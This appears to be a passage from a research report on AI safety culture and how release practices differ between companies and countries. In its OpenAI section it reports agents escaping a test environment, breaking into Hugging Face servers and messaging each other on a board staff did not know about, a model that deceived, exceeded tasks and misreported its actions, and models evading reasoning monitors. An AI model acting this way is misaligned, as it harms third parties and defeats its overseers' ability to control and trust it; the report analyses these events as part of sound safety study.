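OpenAI also restricted its models with strong hacking skills, so a cautious founding culture was not necessary for this decision. By August the two companies had switched their usual roles. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work on its models days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue. Cultural differences in caution don't easily explain a reversal within four months. OpenAI was more likely responding to a serious accident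 it had just had.

### OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. The agents had been leaving one another notes for months on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know existed, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had been monitoring only the work it considered riskiest. It paused training for two weeks and widened its monitoring.

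OpenAI was also preparing to launch GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, so the company expanded its tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Failing to rule out danger was enough to delay the release, so the burden of proof was on showing that the model was safe. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September.

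OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, an update due in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. It was also less accurate than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. An agent with these faults might skip a test and report that it had run it.

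OpenAI's written framework did not require this decision, because deception is not one of the risks it sets thresholds for. The company seems to have applied a norm from outside the framework.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, despite doubts from some of its expert testers. It withdrew the update three days later because it flattered users too much (FXStreet, *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT*, 2025). OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat faults such as deception as reasons to block a launch. It later did so with GPT-6.1 Astra, which is some evidence that it learned from the episode.

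The commercial explanation is also plausible. OpenAI did give up a valuable update, which was expected to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). But customers don't want an agent that misreports its work, so safety and product quality were both reasons to cancel the update. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost an improvement and not its leading product. The company was also expected to go public, and another accident would have come at a bad time.

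OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra in November, gives some idea of how firm the standard was. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This is a milder form of the fault that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's summary compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra and not with the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so it doesn't show whether the new model met the old standard or OpenAI had changed the standard.

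### Normalization of deviance

Standards can change without anyone deciding to change them. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber O-ring seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, even though the design did not allow for erosion. The shuttle came back safely, so they classed the damage as acceptable. They then judged the next flight's damage against the last flight's instead of against the original design.

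On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters for the space shuttle Challenger, argued against launching in freezing weather, but managers overruled them. Engineers had once been required to prove that a flight was safe, but by then anyone who wanted to stop one had to prove that it was unsafe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next day, killing all seven astronauts.

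Past success was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Twenty-four shuttle missions had returned safely before that launch. Even if every launch had carried a 5% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 29% (0.95^24).

A company that follows the decision rule knowingly accepts a risk because the benefit is larger. In Vaughan's account, people accept more risk without realizing it, because they come to think the danger is smaller when nothing has gone wrong yet. They still follow every procedure, so this could happen at a company that complies fully with its safety framework.

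*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI companies. It compares *Challenger* with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and identifies four mechanisms. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. Earlier successes give false assurance. Structural secrecy, an ordinary result of dividing up work, keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. Independent oversight weakens as regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate. Boeing employees, for instance, did much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf, and AI companies now write, run and enforce most of their own safety tests.

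Some of these events resemble the cases above. Google launched Bard under production pressure, and OpenAI's staff did not know what their agents were doing. OpenAI's monitoring record also looks a little like the O-ring case. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because it was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading that kind of monitoring. If OpenAI compares each model only with the last one, small losses in its ability to monitor them could add up to a large one.

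Unlike NASA, which kept flying with damaged seals, OpenAI cancelled a model, paused training and added monitoring to GPT-6 Astra, even though the monitoring used significant computing power. A company that had fully normalized its problems would not have done these things.

Barkett and colleagues call their contribution conceptual rather than empirical. Their three historical cases all ended in disaster, so they show how drift works but not how often it leads to failure. AI companies also discuss the dangers of their own work far more than NASA or Boeing did. A revised policy or a safety researcher's resignation could mean a company is drifting, or that it is adapting sensibly to new information.

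They propose a way to distinguish normalization from learning. Researchers would collect every version of the companies' safety frameworks and model cards, code each change as stricter or looser, and compare the dates with a record of accidents and rival launches. Rules should loosen after rival launches if normalization is occurring, whereas changes should follow new safety information if companies are learning.

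Suppose companies loosened their rules 20 times, and the 30 days after each rival launch cover 60% of the calendar. About 12 of the changes would fall in those periods by chance alone, so finding 18 there would be strong evidence of competitive pressure. However, companies now launch models so often that these periods may cover almost the whole year, and then researchers could learn nothing from the dates alone. They would also need the reasons staff gave at the time, in internal documents or interviews.

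Barkett and colleagues suggest using accounts by former employees as well, several of whom describe standards eroding as one launch after another went well. But people who resign in protest are not a fair sample, so researchers would also have to interview colleagues who stayed.

### Freedom to object

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on similar disasters to recommend senior posts for safety staff and rewards for habitual critics, whom they call curmudgeons. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the O-rings, for example, but the organization did not put their knowledge together or act on it. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of existential risk from future AI, which shows that someone can value internal critics without sharing the industry's larger fears.

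Freedom to object is easier to measure than most parts of safety culture. A company could count how many launches drew a formal objection, how many of those objections got a written answer, and how many delayed or changed the release. It could also compare the later careers of people who objected with those of similar colleagues who did not. It could ask staff in an anonymous survey whether they would raise a concern that might delay a launch. Without the survey, a low number of objections would be hard to interpret, because staff might have been content with the launches or afraid to object.

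OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, tests this freedom. The dismissals became public on 1 October 2026, three days after OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The researchers replied on 8 October with an open letter to several OpenAI oversight groups, including the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

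*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called the violations a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

Korbak said he was told he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

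The two sides could agree on what the researchers sent and still disagree about whether the researchers had permission to send it. A company can welcome objections and also enforce confidentiality, particularly when outside investigators are handling details of a security breach. The most useful missing fact is how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material for reasons unrelated to safety. The researchers' account becomes much more likely if OpenAI only warned those employees, while OpenAI's account becomes much more likely if it dismissed them too.

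The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. The researchers said that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. If employees can't tell which conversations with an outside evaluator are safe, they may have fewer of them, even if OpenAI never meant to discourage criticism. Surveys from before and after October would show whether this happened. The letter alone isn't enough evidence, because the researchers had already left and were in a dispute with the company when they wrote it.

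### What case reports can establish

Cases like these can disprove simple claims. Google's ten-week turn shows that a company can lose its caution faster than its culture could plausibly change, and the GPT-6.1 Astra case shows that a company may hold back a model even when its written framework doesn't require it to. Cases can also establish the order of events, which rules out some explanations, such as the idea that a government request caused the Mythos restriction.

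These cases can't show how much of the difference between companies is due to culture. We can't know, for example, what Google would have done in 2022 without a search business. Most of the evidence also comes from the companies or from people in dispute with them, and the cases that become public are unusual. OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. If other companies have dropped models for similar reasons without announcing it, they are more cautious than they appear.

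## How release practice differs between countries

American companies made all six of those decisions, so the cases can't show whether nationality matters. Chinese companies publish the weights of their strongest models much more often than American companies do. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 22 models from five Chinese developers ranked above the best American open-weight model on a user-voted leaderboard on 4 December 2025.

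Chinese and American developers differ in many ways besides nationality, so comparing companies within China is a better test of national culture than comparing China with the United States.

### Why Chinese companies publish weights

In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng described releasing models openly as more a cultural act than a commercial one, because it earns a company respect and attracts talented people. He also argued that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary lead, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage is its staff and what they learn.

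This claim is more about DeepSeek's organizational culture than about China. In the same interview, Liang complained that Chinese technology companies had grown used to following inventions made elsewhere, so he was presenting DeepSeek as an exception to a national habit. Meinhardt and colleagues report that researchers at several Chinese laboratories value open release as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community, but researchers in Paris or California could easily value it for the same reason.

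DeepSeek could also publish openly without needing to earn much from its models at first, because the hedge fund it grew out of, High-Flyer, paid for its research. DeepSeek has kept publishing since it became famous, which supports Liang's explanation, but openness has also continued to suit the company's circumstances.

The most important of those circumstances is a shortage of chips. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Liang told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent under $40 billion. Because users of an open model supply their own hardware, a Chinese developer that publishes weights can save more of its chips for training the next model.

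A chip shortage doesn't always lead to openness, though. Anthropic was also short of chips, but it could restrict Claude Mythos to a few customers because large organizations would pay high prices for a model they couldn't get elsewhere. A company with a weaker model and less trusted hosting would find this much harder.

Foreign distrust is a particular problem for Chinese companies. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, its director of product, said its leaders changed their minds after DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025. R1 showed them that a company could become famous for an open model and still earn money from API access and partnerships. Li added that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API." An American business that downloads the weights can run the model on its own computers without sending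 data to China.

Chinese chipmakers also benefit when a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, because Huawei and other domestic chipmakers can adapt their hardware and software to the model directly. They need the help because developers around the world write AI software for Nvidia's chips, which makes it hard to switch to another supplier. Huawei's chips are also less powerful. By Liang's estimate, it takes four of them to match one from Nvidia.

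Open models also spread Chinese influence. Singapore's national AI program built a model on Alibaba's Qwen, and developers have published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang cite, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them.

The benefits to chipmakers and to Chinese influence better explain why Beijing would approve of open weights than why a company would publish them, because most of those benefits go to the country or to other companies. DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Its founder was invited to meet China's premier only after its V3 model had attracted wide attention. Government policy therefore probably didn't cause DeepSeek's early openness, although it may have helped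 sustain it and encouraged other companies to follow.

### Differences among Chinese companies

If national culture were the main cause of open release, Chinese companies would treat their best models alike. They don't, as the table shows.

| Developer | Resources | Treatment of its strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hedge-fund backing, no large cloud business | Publishes the weights |
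| Moonshot | Start-up with investment from larger technology companies | Published Kimi K3 in July 2026 |
| Z.ai | Start-up with corporate and state investors | Closed in 2024, published after DeepSeek R1 |
| Baidu | Search engine and cloud business | Mainly closed until June 2025, then published Ernie 4.5 |
| Alibaba | China's leading cloud provider | Closed Qwen 3 Max and the top Qwen 3.6 model, then published Qwen 3.8 Max |
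| ByteDance | TikTok's owner, with popular apps and its own data centers | Keeps its Doubao models closed |

The start-ups publish their models, while the companies that have held back their best ones are large and can serve many customers themselves. A closed model can also bring a cloud provider customers who then buy storage and other services. Meinhardt and colleagues list ByteDance among the companies pursuing open models, but it sells access to its most important models.

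Baidu fits this pattern less well, because it has its own cloud business and still opened its models. Its chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, and he was still in charge when the policy changed. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the change to competition from successful open models. Baidu and Z.ai both reversed their policies soon after R1 was released, and national culture could hardly have changed that fast. Google similarly abandoned its caution soon after ChatGPT came out.

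Alibaba's case also shows that people within one company can disagree about how to release models. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that its technical team wanted to publish weights in full, while managers cared more about revenue from the API. Cheung and Wang suggest that this dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then the chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business. Both sides worked for the same Chinese company, so neither national culture nor law can explain why they disagreed. The disagreement may have come from their professional values or from the targets each group had to meet.

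Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, considers business strategy the most likely reason that Alibaba kept its top Qwen 3.6 model closed. When Alibaba published the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max, it sought a share of the revenue of companies that host its models, as Moonshot had before it. If those companies pay, a developer can earn money from an open model without supplying the chips to run it. Alibaba's technical team may have persuaded the company to publish the weights, or openness may have become more profitable.

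### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). It also topped a leaderboard of open and closed models for designing web pages and other user interfaces. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, said he was surprised that Beijing still allowed a company to publish such a capable model.

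Kimi K3 was less impressive at the skills that worry governments most. Webster reports that a joint US–UK government assessment rated the best recent Chinese models well behind the best American ones at offensive hacking. A developer that counts only the risk a release adds could therefore justify publishing Kimi K3. The assessment also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop or carry out attacks.

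Those weak safeguards are better evidence of a loose release norm at Moonshot than its decision to publish the weights. Scarce chips and foreign distrust give a company reasons to publish weights, but they don't stop it from training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Moonshot may have thought such training had limited value because users can remove it from an open model, but it would still have deterred people without the skill to do so. Moonshot later limited cyber offence in its Kimi models, so the norm may already have changed.

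A senior engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang another reason why publication might do little harm. The engineer said that most people lack the computing power to run China's largest models on a scale that would threaten Chinese national security, and that the United States has enough but already has stronger models.

This argument is weaker for small groups of attackers. Stored at four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up:

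2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 gigabytes

An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 18 chips (1,400 / 80 = 17.5), plus some memory for the text it is processing. Few individuals own that many, but anyone with a modest budget can rent them by the hour. The engineer was also considering only harm to China, so an attack on a hospital in another country wouldn't count.

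Marginal risk also can't explain why most American companies keep even their weaker models closed, while Chinese developers apparently share their best, as Webster notes. The American companies more likely want to protect their revenue and methods, or think the benefit of publishing doesn't justify the effort.

### Development and security in Beijing

The Chinese government could stop these releases but has so far let them continue. President Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China also launched an international AI organization. He also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and for better measures against loss of control.

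Webster traces the pairing of development and security to Xi's 2014 statement that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition of development. China's main regulation on generative AI similarly commits the state to emphasizing both equally. Mandarin generally uses one word for safety and security, so the same phrase can cover a runaway AI system, a cyberattack or a threat to Communist Party rule.

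American officials often treat open weights as a security risk, but Cheung and Wang explain why the Chinese government can see them as a security benefit. A Chinese ministry that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, can't inspect the system and could lose access at any time. A domestic closed model solves the first two problems, but its owner could still cut off the service. If it has the weights, the ministry can run the model offline and train it further on classified data.

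That reasoning may reflect a distinctively Chinese view of security, or any government might reason the same way if companies in a rival country owned most of the best models.

Some Chinese legal scholars want the state to allow ordinary open models and control dangerous ones. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers at a discussion that China's highest court held in May 2026:

| Technology | Proposed control |
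|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Developers file information with the regulator and may publish |
| Strategic and frontier | Developers must pass a security assessment and comply with export controls |
| Core technology bearing on national security | Developers generally may not publish, or may share only within a strictly controlled group |

Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban developers from publishing the weights of any model that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or find flaws in computer systems. Huang's test depends on what a model can do, as do the capability thresholds in American companies' frameworks, while Chen's categories depend more on how important a technology is to the state. A harmless model could therefore fall into Chen's strictest tier because China wanted to keep an advantage.

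Cheung and Wang argue that Beijing is moving toward some version of this tiered approach. The Ministry of Commerce has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models, and state television has explained the idea to the public through a commentary account. ChinaTechNews.com's *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delay* (2026) reports that officials also discussed restricting foreign access to models that companies had not yet released. A company can't keep published weights inside China, so it would have to keep the weights of any domestic-only model private.

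Webster is more cautious and argues that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance development and security. His position fits the evidence better, because by August 2026 the tiers were still a proposal and Chinese companies were still publishing their best models. He expects officials to intervene only when a security risk they can't reduce outweighs the economic and reputational benefits of openness.

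He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead China to ban open weights, since the state already monitors the country's internet closely and the models come with some political censorship. A serious cyberattack is a more plausible trigger, as is proof that a model can help someone make a new pathogen. Even then, officials might instead require companies to remove dangerous information from training data.

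Being behind the United States also gives Chinese officials a reason to wait. Webster cites a common Silicon Valley estimate that the best open Chinese models trail the best American ones by about six months. If a new capability turns out to be dangerous, Americans will probably encounter it first, and China can then block its own companies' next releases. This strategy would stop working if a Chinese company took the lead.

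### American government intervention in 2026

The US government had mostly left release decisions to companies until June 2026. It then intervened twice in a month, as the timeline shows.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | The White House postpones an executive order on advanced AI |
| 2 June | President Trump signs a nearly identical order, which calls for voluntary reviews |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models |
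| 26 June | OpenAI limits access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on Anthropic |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 4 August | Companies discuss the voluntary framework at the White House |

The 12 June order covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains its probable legal basis. American export controls cover technology as well as goods, and treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The Commerce Department can impose a license requirement on a single company immediately by letter. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

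U.S. export controls are better suited to model weights than to chatbots, whose users never receive the weights. The controls have not traditionally applied when foreigners use American software online, but the House of Representatives passed a bill in January that would change that.

The US government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous Fable 5 was. A tester, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the technique could make a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

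Anthropic was making a marginal-risk argument, the same kind that supports publishing Kimi K3. It added that if the government applied its standard to everyone, nearly all new frontier model releases would stop. The order ended after 18 days, when Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

This order did not apply an existing national norm. Under such a norm, companies would have known in advance what they had to show, and the government would have treated similar models alike. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points out that the government had neither a formal testing process nor an agreed threshold. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills.

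The president's 2 June order had ruled out mandatory licensing, but R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the action against Anthropic ten days later as a compulsory approval system. Politics may also have influenced the action. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

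The government was less strict with OpenAI. OpenAI's tests had placed GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the series, below the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking, so its framework didn't forbid a release. At the government's request, OpenAI still released the model first to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

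Government experts then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer their questions. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that OpenAI received approval for the public launch. A White House official denied this and said that companies need no permission to release a model. The text of the June order indeed requires no permission. But OpenAI had agreed to wait two weeks after the government forced its main rival to withdraw two models, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

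By August the government had something closer to a regular procedure. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets developers give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Google also gave the government early access to a model in July, as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Within two months, three leading companies had therefore worked with officials on releases.

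Such repeated cooperation can become a norm, but secrecy makes that harder. The White House still hadn't published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that much of the industry didn't know its thresholds or which partners would get early access. Even companies that had discussed the framework with officials lacked a clear definition of a covered model. One person told Axios for *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) that the government was in effect relying on companies to know when they were developing a covered model.

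The framework also leaves out open models, covering only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, as Axios reports in *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Concern about risk can't fully explain this choice, because a company can't undo an open release. The exclusion is consistent with the administration's desire for American open models to compete with Chinese ones. As a result, an American company can face more government scrutiny for selling access to a model than for publishing it.

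The American actions of June 2026 were therefore an improvised response that the government later tried to organize, not evidence of a settled American attitude to risk. That summer, the American and Chinese governments both treated powerful models as strategic assets, despite their very different regulatory traditions. The United States cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models, and Chinese officials discussed keeping their country's best models from foreigners.

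### France, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea

France's leading developer, Mistral, has released its models much as Alibaba has. It became known in 2023 for publishing its models' weights. In February 2024 it kept its strongest model, Mistral Large, closed and sold access through its own service and Microsoft's cloud. In December 2025 it published the weights of Mistral Large 3, the only European model among the 25 highest-ranked open models in Meinhardt and colleagues' table.

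Mistral has fewer chips than the American leaders and sells to European companies and governments that want to run AI on their own computers. The EU's AI Act gives it a small additional reason to publish its models by exempting open models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks. These rules were not yet in force when Mistral decided to keep Mistral Large closed in 2024, so they don't explain that decision.

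In the United Arab Emirates, the Technology Innovation Institute released its Falcon 40B model in 2023. The model's first license required royalties from some commercial users, but the institute soon dropped that condition. Abu Dhabi's government funds the institute, so it doesn't need to rely on income from selling access. Releasing an open model also brought the country international attention.

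In August 2025 the South Korean government chose five teams to develop national AI models and offered them chips and data. It wanted the teams to share their models so that other Korean companies could build on them. Openness was partly a condition of public support, so it is weak evidence of what the companies would have chosen for themselves.

A country's discomfort with the unknown is unlikely to have a large effect on whether its developers publish their models' weights. The cultural measure most relevant to release is Hofstede's scale for uncertainty avoidance, which runs from about 0 to 100. China scores 30, the United States 46, South Korea 85 and France 86. If this discomfort made developers keep their weights private, China would be the most open of the four, followed by the United States, and South Korea and France would be the most closed. China fits this prediction, but France's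 leading developer publishes the weights of its best model and most leading American developers don't. Four countries are too few to rule out a small effect.

### National borders and company position

Much of the apparent difference between countries reflects each company's circumstances. In both China and France, companies that trail the leaders, lack chips or need to win customers' trust tend to publish their models' weights. Companies that can sell access to many customers are more likely to keep their best models closed, as ByteDance does in China and OpenAI does in the United States. Z.ai, Baidu, Alibaba and Mistral all changed their release practices within a year or two, though each stayed in the same country.

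A company's nationality still matters because it helps determine the company's position. American export controls are one reason Chinese companies are short of chips, and a Chinese company faces distrust abroad even if its product is excellent. Governments can also override a company's choice, as happened to Anthropic in June. These effects come from law, trade and rivalry between states, so Chinese and American executives could respond to them differently even if they had the same values.

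The causes overlap too closely to say exactly how much each contributes. The companies with the most capable models are American and have comparatively many chips, while most of the companies that publish near-frontier weights are Chinese and short of chips. The most informative case would be a Chinese developer with a clear lead over its American rivals and enough chips to serve customers worldwide. If it still published the weights of its best model, Liang's cultural explanation would become much more convincing.

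## What surveys and interviews show about attitudes to release

If culture affects release decisions, people who build AI in different countries or companies should disagree about risk and openness. Researchers have asked them about both, but seldom about release itself.

### People who build AI products

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. About two-thirds of the studies used interviews. They concern responsible AI, meaning efforts to make AI systems fair, transparent, private and safe. Much of this research involves ordinary products in fields such as finance and healthcare, so it is only indirect evidence about the release of frontier models.

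The review describes national differences. German practitioners linked their concern for equity and privacy to traditions such as works councils, which represent employees inside companies. Norwegian practitioners wanted users to have a say in design, as is common in Norway. In several studies of Asian practitioners, many technically trained staff were enthusiastic about progress and played down responsible AI.

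A 2023 study by Di directly compared Chinese and American practitioners. The Americans worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while the Chinese hoped it would reduce income gaps between regions. Deng and colleagues treat the Chinese answers as a sign of low awareness of responsible AI. But regional income gaps are also a fairness issue, so the Chinese practitioners may have had as many concerns as the Americans, but different ones.

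Law explains some of these apparent cultural differences. European practitioners often said they learned about responsible AI through the EU's data protection law, and Australians cited their government's AI ethics principles. German works councils also have legal rights. In the United States and Britain, practitioners more often learned about the subject from a new employer policy or from public debate.

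Organizational culture matters too. The Asian practitioners who played down responsible AI often said their companies put innovation ahead of ethics, but Western practitioners complained of much the same thing. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI work. Only nine of the 161 included anyone from Asia, so more than 110 of the papers that report this had no Asian participants.

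Staff often met resistance from leaders when responsible-AI work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups found it especially hard to make time for this work because they were struggling to survive. A small company may therefore look careless about risk when it is mainly short of staff and money.

Attitudes also changed faster than national culture normally does. Before 2023, many developers had not considered fairness or transparency relevant to their work, but later participants usually had. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

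Few participants are Asian, so any conclusion about China or Asia is weak. Deng and colleagues give inconsistent figures for American participation, about 80% of papers in one place and 38% in another, but they are clear that the samples are mostly Western. Interview studies are also small, averaging 27 participants, and a researcher who interviews that many people at a few companies can't easily separate the country's influence from the companies'.

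### Researchers' and experts' views on open models

In the largest survey to ask AI researchers about openness, most respondents agreed that "Advanced AI models should be open-source" (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). In June and July 2024, the survey team invited 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online. They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited.

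Some of them may have supported openness to limit the power of large companies, and not necessarily because they thought open models were safe. A majority also said that the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked what one thing worried people most about AI, the most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%. Publishing a model's weights makes malicious use harder to prevent.

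The question also didn't define "open source". Respondents might have disagreed about whether it meant publishing only a model's weights or the training data and code as well. Someone could also want scientists to be able to inspect a model without wanting everyone to be able to download it.

O'Donovan and colleagues did not break this answer down by country or employer. Their sample was large enough for a rough comparison between countries, since about 300 of the respondents who named a country worked in China and about 940 in the United States. If these were random samples, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them would be at most:

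1.96 × √(0.25/300 + 0.25/940) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points

A larger gap would therefore be unlikely to arise by chance. But the samples were not random, and the survey was available only in English. It probably missed Chinese engineers who don't publish in English, including some who work on commercial models.

The reported comparisons show modest differences. British researchers did not differ substantially from the others on any major issue. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI, but similar shares of company researchers (43%) and academics (47%) wanted AI companies to get explicit permission before training on a creator's work. About three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organizations, so the survey is better evidence about the research community than about the companies that release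 frontier models.

Interviews from the same year compare two countries more directly. For *How Experts in China and the United Kingdom View AI Risks*, Xu and Castro (2024) interviewed 19 experts from China and five from the United Kingdom between March and June 2024. They recruited from universities, technology companies, research institutes and consultancies.

All 24 experts saw significant benefits in open models. They thought outsiders could inspect these models more thoroughly and independent developers could build on work they could not afford to do themselves. Both groups named malicious use as the main risk. Experts in each country argued that a determined attacker would succeed with either an open or a closed model, and one Chinese expert said "whether the model is open or closed does not matter."

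This resembles the marginal-risk argument for publishing weights, but it leaves out the control that the developer of a closed model keeps. The experts were also speaking about the models of 2024, two years before Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos over its hacking skills, and they might answer differently now.

Xu and Castro also asked the experts what worried them most about AI safety and counted only each expert's first answer. Seventeen named unsafe or unreliable systems, four named harms to society and three named existential risks, meaning irreversible global catastrophes. British experts were more concerned about children and jobs, while some Chinese experts worried about existential threats and AI weapons, which doesn't fit the idea that Chinese specialists care only about progress. However, only five of the experts were British, so interviewing one different person could have changed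 the comparison.

The clearest national disagreement was about who should lead international cooperation. Several British experts suggested a country outside the rivalry between the United States and China, such as Britain. All the Chinese experts preferred the United Nations or another body open to all. Twenty of the 24 experts named geopolitics as a barrier to cooperation, and two named cultural differences.

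### How newspapers cover openness

Newspapers may influence what people think about open models, and they give some idea of which opinions are acceptable in public. In *One of Silicon Valley’s Most Divisive Topics*, Paris, Guo and Moon analysed 223 articles published between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 104 came from four American newspapers, 65 from *Le Monde* in France and 54 from *China Daily*, an English-language newspaper owned by the Chinese state.

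Across all the articles, 66% mentioned a societal benefit of openness and 32% mentioned a risk. *China Daily* was consistently positive and was the only newspaper that never mentioned a debate between supporters of open and closed models. American coverage was not uniformly cautious. *USA Today* also wrote much more about benefits than risks, although it supplied only five articles.

*China Daily*'s coverage is not good evidence of Chinese public opinion, because the state censors the Chinese press and the newspaper is aimed largely at foreigners. Paris and colleagues chose it because the researcher who read the articles knew only English and French. They also cite a 2024 *New York Times* article describing an intense debate in China over whether companies should share their technology or keep it secret. The disagreement inside Alibaba over publishing weights is a later example of the same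 debate.

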